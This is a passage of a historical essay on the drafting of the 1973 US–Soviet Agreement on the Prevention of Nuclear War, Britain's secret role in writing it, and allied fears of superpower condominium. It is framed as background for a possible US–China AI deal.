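# Allied and Chinese fears of superpower condominium after the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, and what they suggest about a US–China AI deal

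## The 1973 Agreement and why a pact between rivals can alarm allies

President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* in Washington on 22 June 1973. The pact, eight short articles long, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to consult each other urgently whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear war, whether between themselves or elsewhere. Several American allies and China objected, for reasons that differed considerably from one government to the next. The episode has some bearing on the present because the United States and China, also rivals whose dealings affect many other states, have been making arrangements about artificial intelligence since 2024.

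### Parity and the defence of Western Europe

The 1973 Agreement was a product of détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the late 1960s and 1970s. At a Moscow summit in May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first accords from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and a twelve-point statement of good conduct called the Basic Principles. Nixon ran the policy with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. Kissinger (1982) argued in *The Detente Dilemma* that containment and détente belonged in one policy, because a president had to both resist Soviet expansion and guard against a global confrontation.

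SALT also formalized strategic parity, the rough equality of the two superpowers' long-range nuclear forces. Parity looked like stability between Washington and Moscow, but it was awkward for Western Europe because the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) had long relied on American nuclear weapons to offset Soviet conventional (non-nuclear) forces much larger than its own. Under this arrangement, known as extended deterrence, the United States promised to use its own forces, including nuclear ones, to protect its allies. NATO's strategy of flexible response, adopted in 1967, was to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces, turn to nuclear weapons on the battlefield if the allies were losing, and rely as a last resort on an American strike against the Soviet Union itself.

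The strategy depended on Soviet leaders believing that a conventional war might escalate to all-out nuclear war. That was fairly easy to believe while the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Under parity, an American president who ordered an all-out nuclear strike would expect Soviet missiles on American cities in return. Kissinger warned in April 1973 that under parity a strategy of massive nuclear retaliation "invites mutual suicide". Kleiman (1973), a New York Times journalist on leave in London, quoted the remark that autumn in *Preventing Nuclear War* as one reason Europeans were nervous. His report is among the fullest contemporary accounts of how Europeans reacted to the 1973 Agreement.

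A no-first-use pledge, a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war, would have undone this defence, because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. Soviet planners could have prepared an attack with tanks and infantry knowing that the United States had promised not to answer it with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would have given up much less by making the same pledge, since the side with the larger army has less need to go first. The Soviet general staff might have given the American pledge little weight, since governments do break promises in war. But extended deterrence has to convince allies as well as the enemy, and a West German government would have had to explain to its voters why the United States had publicly ruled out the first use of nuclear weapons on which their defence depended.

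### From a Soviet draft treaty to the final text

The Soviet Union had made an earlier, cruder version of the proposal during the SALT talks in 1970, when its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, handed his American counterpart a note at a concert in Vienna. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that period, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance of the two powers against countries guilty of "provocative acts". Kleiman, drawing on John Newhouse's history of SALT, dates the formal version to 10 July 1970. Under its terms, if the two governments learned that a third nuclear power was planning a provocative attack, they would act jointly to prevent it, or retaliate jointly if they were too late. China was the obvious target, though Britain and France were also third nuclear powers. The United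 States refused at once and quickly told the other NATO governments, so that they would not hear of the proposal elsewhere and conclude that SALT was a cover for joint rule.

In 1972 Moscow came back with a different proposal, a treaty in which the two powers would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Accounts disagree about when. The earliest firm date for a Soviet text is 12 May 1972, ten days before the Moscow summit opened. That date appears on a top-secret record from Kissinger's office, *Soviet Proposal for Treaty on Nuclear Weapons* (1972), which contains a Soviet note with a draft treaty. The State Department's official history of the 1973 Agreement starts too late, with "general ideas" exchanged in the last session of the summit at the end of May. Kissinger told reporters much the same in June 1973, adding that the Soviets had by then raised the matter three times.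 Some accounts go back further, to Kissinger's visit to Moscow in April 1972, and Brezhnev may well have floated the idea in conversation then.

By September the Soviet draft had three main articles, which survive in the notes to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 2 October 1972. Article I would commit the two powers "not to use nuclear weapons against each other". This went further than no-first-use because it also ruled out retaliation, but it covered only the two of them and so could imply a right to use nuclear weapons against other countries. American officials told Chinese representatives in 1972 that they could not consider an agreement with that implication. Article II would commit the two powers to prevent situations in which the actions of third states dragged them into a nuclear collision, and to "apply all efforts" to stop other countries' wars from becoming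 nuclear. Article III left untouched their obligations to other states and the right of self-defence.

In July 1972 the Americans asked Dobrynin how such a treaty would apply in three cases, including a Soviet attack on West Germany with conventional weapons alone. The answers came in the US State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, which Dobrynin delivered on 7 September. The Soviet leaders conceded that either power could use nuclear weapons to meet its obligations to a NATO or Warsaw Pact ally under attack, but said both should "localize" that use and do nothing to increase the danger of their own two countries becoming targets. They refused to let either power use nuclear weapons against the other in the remaining two cases, which were helping a state with which it had no treaty, for example in the Middle East, and responding to a danger to the global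 balance, for example if Soviet or American troops entered India. They argued that exceptions like those would make the treaty almost pointless.

The concession on allies was less generous than it looks. The Soviet leaders didn't say where the localized weapons would land, but if the weapons were to spare both American and Soviet territory, they would have fallen on the countries in between. In a war begun in central Europe, that meant above all the two German states. Europeans already suspected that parity would lead to this. *16th Annual Conference* (Klein, De Boers and colleagues, 1978), a set of papers for a Christian council on defence and disarmament, recorded the worry that the SALT accords would turn the two superpowers' territory into sanctuaries and make limited wars in Europe more likely.

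The Soviet government was meanwhile publicly making a similar case. The US State Department's *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972), which Soviet representatives delivered on 13 September, announced a declaration for the United Nations General Assembly that combined a general commitment not to use force with a permanent ban on using nuclear weapons. The Americans had reason to like the general commitment. If the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear promise, the United States could make it depend on a promise not to use force at all, which would also cover the larger Soviet army.

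Kissinger presented a counter-draft on 2 October 1972, over lunch at the Soviet embassy with Dobrynin and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. It made the ban on nuclear use a goal, and said the two countries would "work toward the establishment of binding obligations" that would rule out such use. The goal presupposed that both had effectively given up the threat or use of force against each other, each other's allies and third countries. Gromyko thought the draft weaker than the Basic Principles and found in it "not the slightest sign" of his Article I. He told Kissinger that refusing the obligation amounted to justifying the use of nuclear weapons. Dobrynin asked whether the Americans intended to use them. "Obviously not", Kissinger answered, and explained that America's allies relied more on nuclear weapons in their thinking about their own defence. Dobrynin replied that Article III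 already covered alliances.

The reply was fair, given what the Soviet leaders had conceded in September, and it points to the problem with the whole proposal. The world would have read a flat renunciation in the first article. The understanding that it lapsed if Soviet tanks crossed into West Germany would have rested on a general clause in the third article and a confidential message that no ally had seen. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he had regarded the original draft as a dangerous manoeuvre, but the US State Department record shows him being more accommodating at the meeting. He ended by suggesting that the Americans see whether they could "essentially accept" Article I and put their qualifications elsewhere. He was probably playing for time, since he also asked Gromyko not to treat this as a formal reply, and the Americans never accepted the article. Even so, the transcript would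 not have reassured an ally who read it.

Over the following months the American side, with drafting help from a British diplomat that both governments kept secret, turned the renunciation into what Kissinger later called "a somewhat banal statement that our objective was peace". The article on other countries' conflicts, versions of which had appeared in both the Soviet draft and Kissinger's counter-draft, was expanded into a duty to consult in the final text. The Americans had concentrated on the renunciation, which threatened NATO's strategy, and accepted the article that made the charge of joint rule most plausible.

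### What the articles bind the two powers to do

In Article I the parties agree that removing the danger of nuclear war, and of the use of nuclear weapons, is "an objective of their policies". They therefore agree to act in ways that prevent situations that could dangerously worsen their relations, avoid military confrontations, and exclude nuclear war between themselves or between either of them and any other country. The article commits them to this conduct, but it names no circumstance in which they must refrain from using a nuclear weapon.

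Article II deals with force of every kind. Each party will "proceed from the premise" that it will refrain from threatening or using force against the other, the other's allies and other countries, in circumstances that may endanger international peace and security. The American idea from October 1972 survives here, since the nuclear objective of Article I now rests on restraint in general. The wording is loose, however. A government that wanted to use force could deny that the circumstances endangered international peace, and no article provides for a judge. (Article III merely applies the purposes of the pact to each party's relations with everyone else.)

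The operative duty is in Article IV. The two governments must "immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other" and make every effort to avert the risk if, at any time,

- relations between the two of them appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict;
- relations between one of them and some other country appear to involve such a risk;
- relations between countries outside the pact appear to involve a risk of nuclear war between the two of them, or between one of them and another country.

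If a quarrel between Moscow and Paris had raised the risk of nuclear war, the agreement would have required Washington and Moscow to consult each other, but not France. The same was true of a clash on the Soviet–Chinese border or a war between Israel and Egypt. The two powers would also judge for themselves when a risk "appeared" to exist, so they could open talks on another state's affairs whenever they both saw reason to.

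Under Article V, each party "shall be free to inform" the United Nations and allied or other governments of the progress and outcome of the talks. The two powers must consult each other, but Article V only permits them to inform other governments. It does not require them to consult a state, which would mean asking for its views while they can still change the outcome, even when the talks are about that state's territory. The State Department's commentary adds that the United States of course applies the clause to its allies, but that is a statement of American intent and gave no assurance to China or the Soviet Union's allies. Kleiman also noted that a White House fact sheet issued with the text denied that secret bilateral consultations were involved, and he pointed out that a freedom to inform others does not rule out secrecy.

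Article VI addressed allied worries. It says that nothing in the pact affects the right of individual or collective self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, the provisions of the Charter, or either party's obligations "towards its allies or other countries in treaties, agreements, and other appropriate documents". The most urgent question for allies was whether the United States would now have to talk to Moscow before defending them, and under this wording it would not. The twelfth of the two governments' earlier Basic Principles, as reproduced in the United Nations' *Joint Soviet-United States Communique*, also leaves earlier obligations to other countries unaffected, and the Soviet draft of September 1972 had a similar clause. Because Article VI repeated standard language that Moscow itself had offered, it was probably less convincing as a reassurance.

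The savings clause also preserved only existing obligations. The North Atlantic Treaty commits each member, if another is attacked, to take "such action as it deems necessary", so an American president who chose to spend the first day of a war talking to Brezhnev would have complied with both the treaty and the 1973 Agreement. Europeans had always relied on their estimate of how an American president would behave as well as on the legal wording, and a savings clause could not protect that estimate.

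### Why each side signed, and what each made of it

Brezhnev's spokesman called the agreement one of the most significant in contemporary international relations, and Soviet commentators, by Kleiman's account, ranked it first among the twenty or so that the two countries had concluded since May 1972. Brezhnev spoke of the two powers' "special responsibility" for universal peace. Kleiman took this to imply that Moscow, having won parity in weapons through SALT, had now won parity in managing crises. Status was therefore one Soviet motive for the agreement, and fear of China was evidently another.

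The 1973 Agreement did not include the renunciation Moscow had first asked for, and Brezhnev kept asking for it. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on his 1974 talks with President Gerald Ford reports that he proposed a treaty under which "we would each agree not to use nuclear weapons against anyone", and suggested wording the preamble to avoid offending allies. This suggests he did not think the 1973 text had settled the matter.

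American officials gave several reasons for signing. Some suggested to Kleiman that the pact was the alternative to a no-first-use agreement, giving Brezhnev a signing ceremony while keeping NATO's strategy intact. Others in the administration presented it as protection for China. Kissinger argued in his memoirs that the Soviet Union could no longer turn on NATO or the Middle East without violating the text, and that the agreement gave Washington a kind of legal framework for resisting a Soviet attack on China. Nixon's own reasoning is less well documented. On a White House tape of 3 May 1973, he appears to tell Kissinger that they had to do this for the sake of another gain like SALT, though a key word is unclear. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 946, Conversation 5 (946-005)*, a log of topics from the morning of the signing, records the two men discussing "legal language" and "obligation"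 before Nixon briefed Congress. Some European officials believed that Brezhnev had exploited Nixon's need for a successful summit during the Watergate scandal.

The first of these reasons has the best support. The 1972 records show the Americans weakening a renunciation they did not want while trying to keep the Soviet Union interested. Watergate may have affected the timing, but it cannot explain the negotiation, which began before the burglary in June 1972. The legal framework was at most a diplomatic convenience, because the phrase "proceed from the premise" would hardly stop a government that had decided to attack.

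American officials played down the agreement from the start. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said, "It does not mean a hell of a lot." Kissinger later called it "marginally useful" and doubted that it had been worth the effort. This view seems to have been sincere, but it was also convenient, because an agreement that meant little could not have done the allies much harm. In the same weeks, Moscow was telling allied governments that the agreement was significant.

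### Condominium and three separate complaints

In law, a condominium is a territory that two states govern jointly, as Britain and France governed the New Hebrides in the Pacific. Critics of détente used the word for joint rule by the two superpowers over matters that also belonged to other states. Kleiman wrote of hostility in Western Europe, Japan and China to the "smell" of condominium. The charge combined three complaints that are better considered separately, because a remedy for one may not address another.

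One fear was that the American promise to defend its allies had weakened. A state that relied on American nuclear weapons could worry that in a crisis Washington would now hesitate, or talk to Moscow first. Klein and colleagues reported that some Europeans saw the 1973 Agreement as an obstacle to flexible response, and as confirmation that the two powers put their own global interests ahead of common alliance policy. Kleiman thought this fear more serious than the talk of condominium, because the pact came just as Nixon and Kissinger were telling Europe to depend less on American strategic weapons.

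Another complaint, which would have stood even if the American guarantee had been completely reliable, was that excluded states had no voice. The two powers had given themselves a standing duty to discuss crises in other countries without including those countries in the talks. Klein and colleagues described a fear among middle and small powers that European security would become a subject for negotiations "over their heads". Some Americans replied that the text only codified existing practice, since Moscow had used the hot line to Washington at the start of the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Kleiman answered that secret talks about the Middle East were different from bilateral management of a crisis over Berlin, which would make a farce of NATO.

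The remaining complaint was that the agreement left third states exposed to attack. If two nuclear powers agree to avoid war with each other, either may feel safer attacking someone else. The Soviet draft had plainly left room for this, since it protected only the two signatories. The final text mentions "other countries" in Articles I and II, and on its face forbids such an attack. Kleiman still thought the Soviet leaders might claim they were free to act against China if they consulted or informed Washington shortly beforehand, though Kissinger denied this. China had no treaty with the United States, so the promise in Article VI about obligations to allies did not protect it.

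The complaints can even conflict. A West German minister worried about the American guarantee wanted an assurance that the United States would fight without waiting for anyone's permission, while a government that objected to having no voice wanted Washington to wait and ask it first. Private assurances about the defence of NATO might fully satisfy the minister but do nothing about the other government's complaint.

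### Abandonment, and Kissinger's own warning

Writers on alliances call the worry about the guarantee "abandonment", an ally's fear that its protector will not act when needed or will bargain away its interests. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose 1984 article is the usual starting point, paired it with "entrapment", the fear of being dragged into a war over an ally's quarrels. When the protector is harsh towards the adversary, its allies worry more about entrapment; when it is friendly, they worry more about abandonment. This explains why European governments that had pressed for détente were alarmed by what it produced, a reaction that irritated American officials. They wanted less danger of war, but did not want Washington to trade away their interests to get it.

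Kissinger had explained the mechanism in 1961, when he was a Harvard professor writing about the run-up to the failed Paris summit of 1960. Western leaders had met the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, one after another and called the meetings conversations. He argued that heads of government cannot merely converse, because the case for such meetings is that only they can make binding decisions. Whatever anyone said to the contrary, "separate conversations raise the possibility of bilateral arrangements". President Dwight Eisenhower had felt obliged to tour Europe before seeing Khrushchev, to prove his good faith. Politicians then made things worse by telling voters that they could bring peace by restraining their more difficult allies, which created pressure for more bilateral talks. Kleiman quoted the passage at length in 1973 and wondered what Professor Kissinger would have written about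 that summer.

Talks between rivals can alarm an ally even if they produce no bargain that harms it. An ally outside the room cannot tell whether the talks were harmless, and a truthful report afterwards sounds the same as an untruthful one, so the ally has to judge by what the two powers could have agreed. Article IV required the two powers to hold such talks, and Article VII set no end date for that requirement.

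### The same charge in 1963 and 1968

A similar dispute had arisen in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China, which were still building their arsenals and wanted to test, refused to join, and Beijing denounced the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly.

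France made the accusation more fully against the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a confidential note of 3 April, called the treaty part of a joint American and Soviet effort to consolidate the world balance "under their dual control". According to the note, France would take no part in an arrangement that would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States".

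The French officials were hardly neutral, but their account of the bargaining is detailed. Washington and Moscow agreed the central definition between themselves in late 1966, and the West Germans learned of it afterwards. When Bonn objected on military grounds, the Americans offered reassuring interpretations of the text and told Moscow about them. Moscow did not respond, and the French officials wrote that its silence could not be taken for consent. Bonn did better on inspections of civilian nuclear industry, where it had the support of Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands and an existing European inspection system to defend. The final article gave them part of what they wanted, although the two powers still presented it as a fait accompli.

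According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the excluded states got even that much because the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed their signatures. They would be almost the only ones taking on commitments, so Washington and Moscow had to give their claims some attention. The 1973 Agreement, by contrast, needed only Nixon's and Brezhnev's signatures.

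## Britain, the ally that secretly helped to write the text

Britain had a say in the text before Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. On 28 July 1972 Kissinger told Sir Burke Trend, the British Cabinet Secretary and Prime Minister Edward Heath's closest official adviser, about the Soviet proposal. For the next eleven months British officials commented on drafts of the reply and wrote parts of them. They called the work Hullabaloo and did not share the code name with Kissinger, but he learned it. According to the White House record of an April 1973 meeting at the British embassy, he asked whether they should now discuss "what you call" Hullabaloo. Britain was apparently the first ally to hear of the proposal, but Kissinger seems to have described it to Chinese representatives earlier, around the time of the May 1972 summit.

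### Brimelow's record of 10 August 1972

Sir Thomas Brimelow, a deputy under-secretary at the Foreign Office, and Patrick Nairne of the Ministry of Defence met Kissinger in Washington on the morning of 10 August and talked for more than two hours. Brimelow wrote his record of the meeting the next day.

Kissinger showed them two Soviet drafts. The first was a plain mutual renunciation, which by his account the Russians had produced during Nixon's visit to Moscow. The second had arrived since Trend's visit and made some provision for each side's allies, but like the first it would have left Moscow freer to act against China. Kissinger said that the United States would not consider an unqualified renunciation. But Nixon did not want to rebuff Brezhnev, so Kissinger needed a counter-proposal within seven to ten days. His staff had written two, but he liked neither and suggested that the visitors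 help with a third.

They drafted it that afternoon with Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser on Europe, and took it back to Kissinger at half past four. He saw at once that Moscow would like little in it except its deference to the two superpowers' status. After some amendments, he accepted it as a working paper for Nixon and British ministers that committed neither side. The British had already looked at the two White House drafts and suggested that any reply stress America's continuing loyalty to its treaties and the United Nations Charter, to limit European allies' doubts.

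Very few people knew about this. Kissinger said that Nixon had not seen the earlier drafts, that no American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposals, and that he had consulted no other NATO government. He let Brimelow take copies of the Soviet texts only on condition that they stayed in Trend's office, and the same condition was to apply to the American record of the talks. Trend promptly sent the British records to the Foreign and Defence Secretaries, which he admitted to Heath was a formal breach of Kissinger's terms.

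Kissinger was consulting Britain, but he thought it imprudent to consult the rest of NATO before he could see a text that Moscow might accept and that would not harm the alliance. By that stage the other allies could have changed very little, so he was in effect planning only to inform them.

Brimelow gave most weight to Kissinger's explanation of why he would not simply refuse. Kissinger said the administration could act firmly in a crisis only if people had seen it working for détente. Kissinger also thought that Soviet negotiators opened with extreme demands and retreated when the other side stayed calm. Brimelow concluded that nobody would talk Nixon and Kissinger out of exploring an agreement. The White House would let the idea go if Moscow dropped it, but would keep the talks going if Moscow sent another draft.

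He wrote that it would be better not to follow up the Soviet proposals, because any text the Soviets might accept was likely to weaken confidence in the American deterrent and raise new doubts in NATO. But he doubted that London could prevent a follow-up, so he recommended making the next message to Brezhnev as harmless as possible. Trend gave Heath similar advice. He saw no American intention to damage the alliance, but warned that the text might damage it anyway.

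London therefore settled for limiting the damage. That choice depended on Brimelow's judgment that Kissinger would not change course. Kissinger had good reason to give that impression, because he wanted Brimelow's help, but the judgment was probably right. Kissinger kept the negotiation going for another ten months, through a presidential election and the first stages of Watergate.

### What British drafting changed

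Brimelow was still drafting in the spring. *Soviets befuddled by British civil service*, a 2006 press report on newly released Foreign Office papers, reposted by webofevil, quotes Kissinger praising a Brimelow draft at the embassy in March 1973. Kissinger said it was longer and vaguer than the American drafts and seemed to convey more but "in fact meant a great deal less". Nixon knew that the British were helping. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 417-3* (1973), a log of a White House tape from 5 March, lists Brimelow, Trend and Sir Denis Greenhill, the head of the Foreign Office, under work on the draft.

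Under the first Soviet draft, the two countries would "undertake the obligation not to use nuclear weapons against each other". The final text replaced this ban with only a description of how the two governments meant to behave. They agreed to "act in such a manner as to" prevent dangerous situations, avoid military confrontations and exclude nuclear war.

The press report goes too far in crediting Brimelow with the final wording. According to the White House record, Kissinger said at the embassy on 19 April that the first article came almost verbatim from the Basic Principles of 1972, and that he had argued with Dobrynin, phrase by phrase, over the part about excluding nuclear war. Brimelow probably contributed more to the approach than to that sentence.

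On 15 May 1973, Kissinger gave Chinese diplomats an annotated copy of the current draft and the Soviet version that preceded it. The White House record of that meeting includes both, which makes later changes to the text easier to follow.

| Subject | Preceding Soviet draft | Draft of May 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of nuclear war | The parties "solemnly agree to remove" it | Removing it is "an objective of their policy" |
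| Nuclear war to be excluded | Between the two powers | Between the two powers, and between either and a third country |
| Conflicts among other states | Consult if they appear to risk any nuclear conflict | Consult only if they appear to risk nuclear war involving the United States or the Soviet Union |
| Whom each power may inform | Allied governments | Allied and other governments, the UN Security Council and the Secretary General |
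| Obligations left untouched | Those in treaties and agreements | Those in "other appropriate instruments" as well, such as presidential letters |

Not all of this was British work. The American notes attribute the narrower clause on other states' conflicts to an "observation" without naming who made it. The observation was probably Chinese, since Kissinger was handing the notes to Chinese diplomats. Brimelow did claim that the British had suggested the freedom to inform other governments, and Kissinger acknowledged that they had objected to a weak phrase in the first article, "attach importance to", which Dobrynin had then agreed to strengthen.

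Britain had also proposed an article, later dropped, that would have set up a joint US–Soviet group to study the problem of nuclear war. The idea may have begun as a delaying tactic. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* (1973) for 2 February records Kissinger at Camp David, apparently with Trend, discussing a commission, delay and how to avoid an obligation. By April Moscow wanted the article removed, and Kissinger had doubts too, mainly about how it would look in Peking. He said of a joint group to study and consult, "What else would a condominium do?" Brimelow gave way at once. He said the article was "not something in which we really believed" and that he had not expected the Russians to accept it. The aim was to "carry them along without engaging yourself in anything specific".

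This negotiating tactic was clever but risky. If Moscow had accepted a proposal it was expected to refuse, the 1973 Agreement might have come with a standing US–Soviet body designed in London, and the charge of joint rule would have been much harder to answer.

The American record of that afternoon contains no British objection to the two powers' duty to consult each other about other countries' crises. British officials had concentrated on the American guarantee, which the original Soviet draft threatened. They had less reason to worry that excluded states would have no voice, because they had private access to Kissinger.

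### American help for the British deterrent

On the same visit in August 1972, Nairne discussed the future of Britain's own nuclear force. Its submarines carried American Polaris missiles, and Britain wanted an upgrade that could get through the missile defences around Moscow. *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr, 2021), a collection of declassified records with commentary, describes a British wish to be able to strike Soviet cities even if the United States stayed out of a war. But Britain could hardly do this without American help. A report to Heath in November 1970, cited in the historian Thomas Robb's article on the quarrel of 1973, called the deterrent "entirely dependent upon our continued access to US information and material".

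At 3.35 on the afternoon of 10 August, less than an hour before Brimelow took the joint draft back to Kissinger, Nairne sat down in the White House Situation Room with James Schlesinger, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Kissinger introduced them and left after five minutes. According to the White House record, Schlesinger offered four possibilities:

- full American support for Super Antelope, a British programme to harden the Polaris warheads and improve their chances of getting through, at about $200 million;
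- five re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads down through the atmosphere) from the newer Poseidon missile, fitted to each Polaris, for $150–175 million;
- Poseidon missiles without the "bus" that lets one missile send warheads to separate targets, for $500–550 million;
- the missile that later became Trident, for $550–600 million.

Schlesinger was only outlining options, and Kissinger had said that a policy decision would come later. All further contact was to go through Kissinger or his deputy, General Alexander Haig. So the same few men controlled the text of the nuclear agreement and the missiles Britain wanted, and they demanded secrecy about both.

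The nuclear text and Britain's submarine missiles repeatedly came up together. According to Kissinger (1973), in *Memorandum for the President's File*, Nixon promised at Camp David on 2 February 1973 that the United States would keep Heath "totally informed" and went straight on to the British interest in Poseidon. In *U.S. Support for British Submarine Missile*, Kissinger (1973) told Nixon on 6 March, the day after a round of talks with Brimelow on the text, that the British wanted to choose an upgrade that spring. Kissinger's new deputy, Scowcroft (1973), reminded him in *British SLBM Upgrade* on 18 April that Nixon had authorized him to offer all four options. The missiles were also on the agenda for the next day's embassy meeting on the text.

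The most suggestive remark comes from a talk between Nixon and Kissinger a few days after Camp David. Kissinger said a Poseidon deal could "keep the British quiet", and Burr adds that he also saw it as giving the United States leverage in the talks with Moscow on the nuclear agreement. This shows that Kissinger was thinking about the two subjects together, but not that there was a bargain with Britain. The leverage was over the Soviet Union, and it isn't clear what the British were to keep quiet about, since he and Nixon had just been discussing how Britain might "block for us" in the European Community.

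There are fairly good reasons to doubt that anyone struck a deal. The American record of Nairne's meeting does not mention the Soviet proposal, and Trend described the deterrent to Heath as a separate issue. Brimelow told Kissinger directly that Britain thought the original Soviet proposal disadvantageous. Officials were also willing to record such links when they made them. In January 1974 Britain agreed to a larger American base on the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia, just as Nixon was approving more help with Super Antelope, and Scowcroft remarked that the British themselves were linking the two. No comparable note about Hullabaloo has surfaced.

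Even without a bargain, though, dependence can limit what a government says. To stop the negotiation, London would probably have had to oppose it openly, by alerting the State Department or raising it in NATO. That would have meant breaking Kissinger's confidence while asking him for missiles, as British officials knew without being told. Brimelow said he did not resist because resistance would fail, and there is no good reason to think he was hiding another motive. But resisting was risky enough that he had little incentive to test whether he was right.

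### A safer text, and the allies who did not know

The case for Britain's help begins with Kissinger's decision to shut out the State Department, which left almost nobody in Washington reading the drafts with NATO's defence in mind. As late as October 1972 he had hinted to Gromyko that he might accept the Soviet renunciation. Brimelow pushed steadily against this, and the text that Nixon signed left NATO free to use nuclear weapons first. Kissinger might have reached the same result without him, since he had ruled out an unqualified renunciation from the start. Even so, the British help probably made the text safer, and a public protest in 1972 might have achieved less.

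This role meant that Britain helped to keep the draft secret from the other allies. At the embassy in April 1973, Kissinger asked what the Americans should say about having spoken to the British. "Nothing", Trend answered, according to the White House record. Kissinger suggested they could admit to having discussed it during the visit. Brimelow then talked of sharing the text with NATO before it became public, and Kissinger said that he first had to share it with the State Department. They agreed that a NATO meeting shortly before Brezhnev's arrival in June would be the efficient time to do it. Nobody in the room proposed consulting the other allies while the wording could still be changed.

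The British had written a clause on the freedom to inform other governments that suited a government in their own position. Brimelow offered it as a safeguard, telling Kissinger that a joint study group was unnecessary so long as Washington had the right to tell third parties what it was doing. Britain was hearing from Kissinger every few weeks, so for London a right to inform was nearly as good as a duty to do so, but it guaranteed nothing to Belgium or Denmark.

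Helping to draft the text also made it awkward for the British to speak for anyone else. A British minister could hardly complain in NATO about a text his own officials had worked on, or explain to a Dutch colleague why he was so calm about it. He also could not easily confide in the French, whose trust Heath badly wanted after taking Britain into the European Community that January.

Britain's role stayed secret. Journalists in 1973, including Kleiman, believed that Heath had learned of the agreement only in its final stages, but his officials had known since July 1972. This mistake suited both governments, because it made Britain look like another neglected ally and hid the fact that Kissinger could consult an ally in confidence and had chosen to consult only Britain.

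### The quarrel of summer 1973

Britain's access to Kissinger protected it only briefly. Within seven weeks of the agreement's signing, Kissinger and Nixon were discussing how to punish Heath's government.

The quarrel was over the "Year of Europe", Kissinger's plan for a joint declaration on relations between the United States and its European allies. The declaration would have tied trade and monetary talks to defence, where Europeans most needed American goodwill (Robb, 2014, *A strained partnership?*). Heath wanted the nine members of the European Community to work out their answer together. Kissinger preferred to settle matters privately with a few governments first, much as he had with Hullabaloo. As late as 30 June, according to an American record of a talk in California, he told the British ambassador, Lord Cromer, that if the United States, Britain, France and West Germany broadly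 agreed, their deputy foreign ministers could meet.

This put the British in a difficult position, because they already had an American draft of the declaration. Heath did not mention it when he saw the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, on 2 July. Robb notes that the concealment led to a bitter dispute with Jobert. Kissinger came to see the Nine's insistence on a common reply as a sign that they were forming a bloc against the United States with Britain's help. Nixon sent Heath a cold letter on 26 July, and Kissinger had an angry meeting with Trend four days later.

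Kissinger now did use the missiles as leverage. Britain had asked that summer whether it could have Poseidon with its full multiple-warhead system, and Kissinger refused. He and Schlesinger had technical and political objections, including trouble in Congress and the arms talks with Moscow. But Burr also quotes Kissinger telling Schlesinger that they wanted to stop Europe "developing their unity as a bloc against us". He wanted to do this by keeping the French hoping to get ahead of the British, which would not work if Britain received the better missile. Schlesinger asked whether to string the British along with the prospect of getting it, and Kissinger seemed to agree. He had already told a British diplomat that the odds were 51 to 49, with Nixon inclined to fight for it.

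Kissinger also used intelligence co-operation to put pressure on Britain. In a telephone call with Nixon on 9 August, he urged that "we should show our teeth". The University of Warwick's *Transcript of Nixon phone call reveals depth of collapse* (2011), a press release on research by the intelligence historian Richard Aldrich, reports that Kissinger then cut off the special intelligence relationship that dated from the Second World War. Robb writes that he cancelled nuclear co-operation as well, to make London more forthcoming.

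It is unclear how much co-operation the United States stopped, or for how long. Robb notes that other historians mention only a later interruption, after the October war, and his book describes intelligence and nuclear co-operation as continuing through the period despite suspensions. Work on Super Antelope survived, since Nixon approved further help in January 1974. The safest reading is that Kissinger ordered a real but limited cut in August. Robb judges that the pressure worked on Heath, but that is hard to reconcile with Heath's decision, two months later, to restrict American spy flights from British bases.

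## France and the charge that two powers were deciding for Europe

President Georges Pompidou of France knew about the agreement by the end of May 1973, three weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. A West German minister told Kleiman that the only NATO leaders Washington had informed late in the negotiation were Pompidou, Heath and the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, and that it had sworn them to secrecy. The minister was wrong about Heath but probably right about Pompidou. France later made the charge of condominium more loudly than any other ally, but its strongest statements date from the autumn, after war broke out in the Middle East. Pompidou's private remarks before the signing were milder and mostly about parity and American troops.

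### Reykjavik, three weeks before the signing

Nixon and Pompidou met in Reykjavik on 31 May. According to the US State Department record, Nixon said that Moscow had first wanted a bilateral treaty, which he had refused because it would have harmed his European allies and China. He said the new wording restrained the Soviet Union from starting a war against an ally or any third country, and left "enough escape clauses that the U.S. deterrent will remain real". He himself raised condominium several times, describing it as a Soviet aim that he would fight. Kissinger added that closer ties with Europe were the best guarantee against a condominium "that this President will not establish but that one of his successors might". This was an odd reassurance, because the agreement had no end date and would still be in force under those successors.

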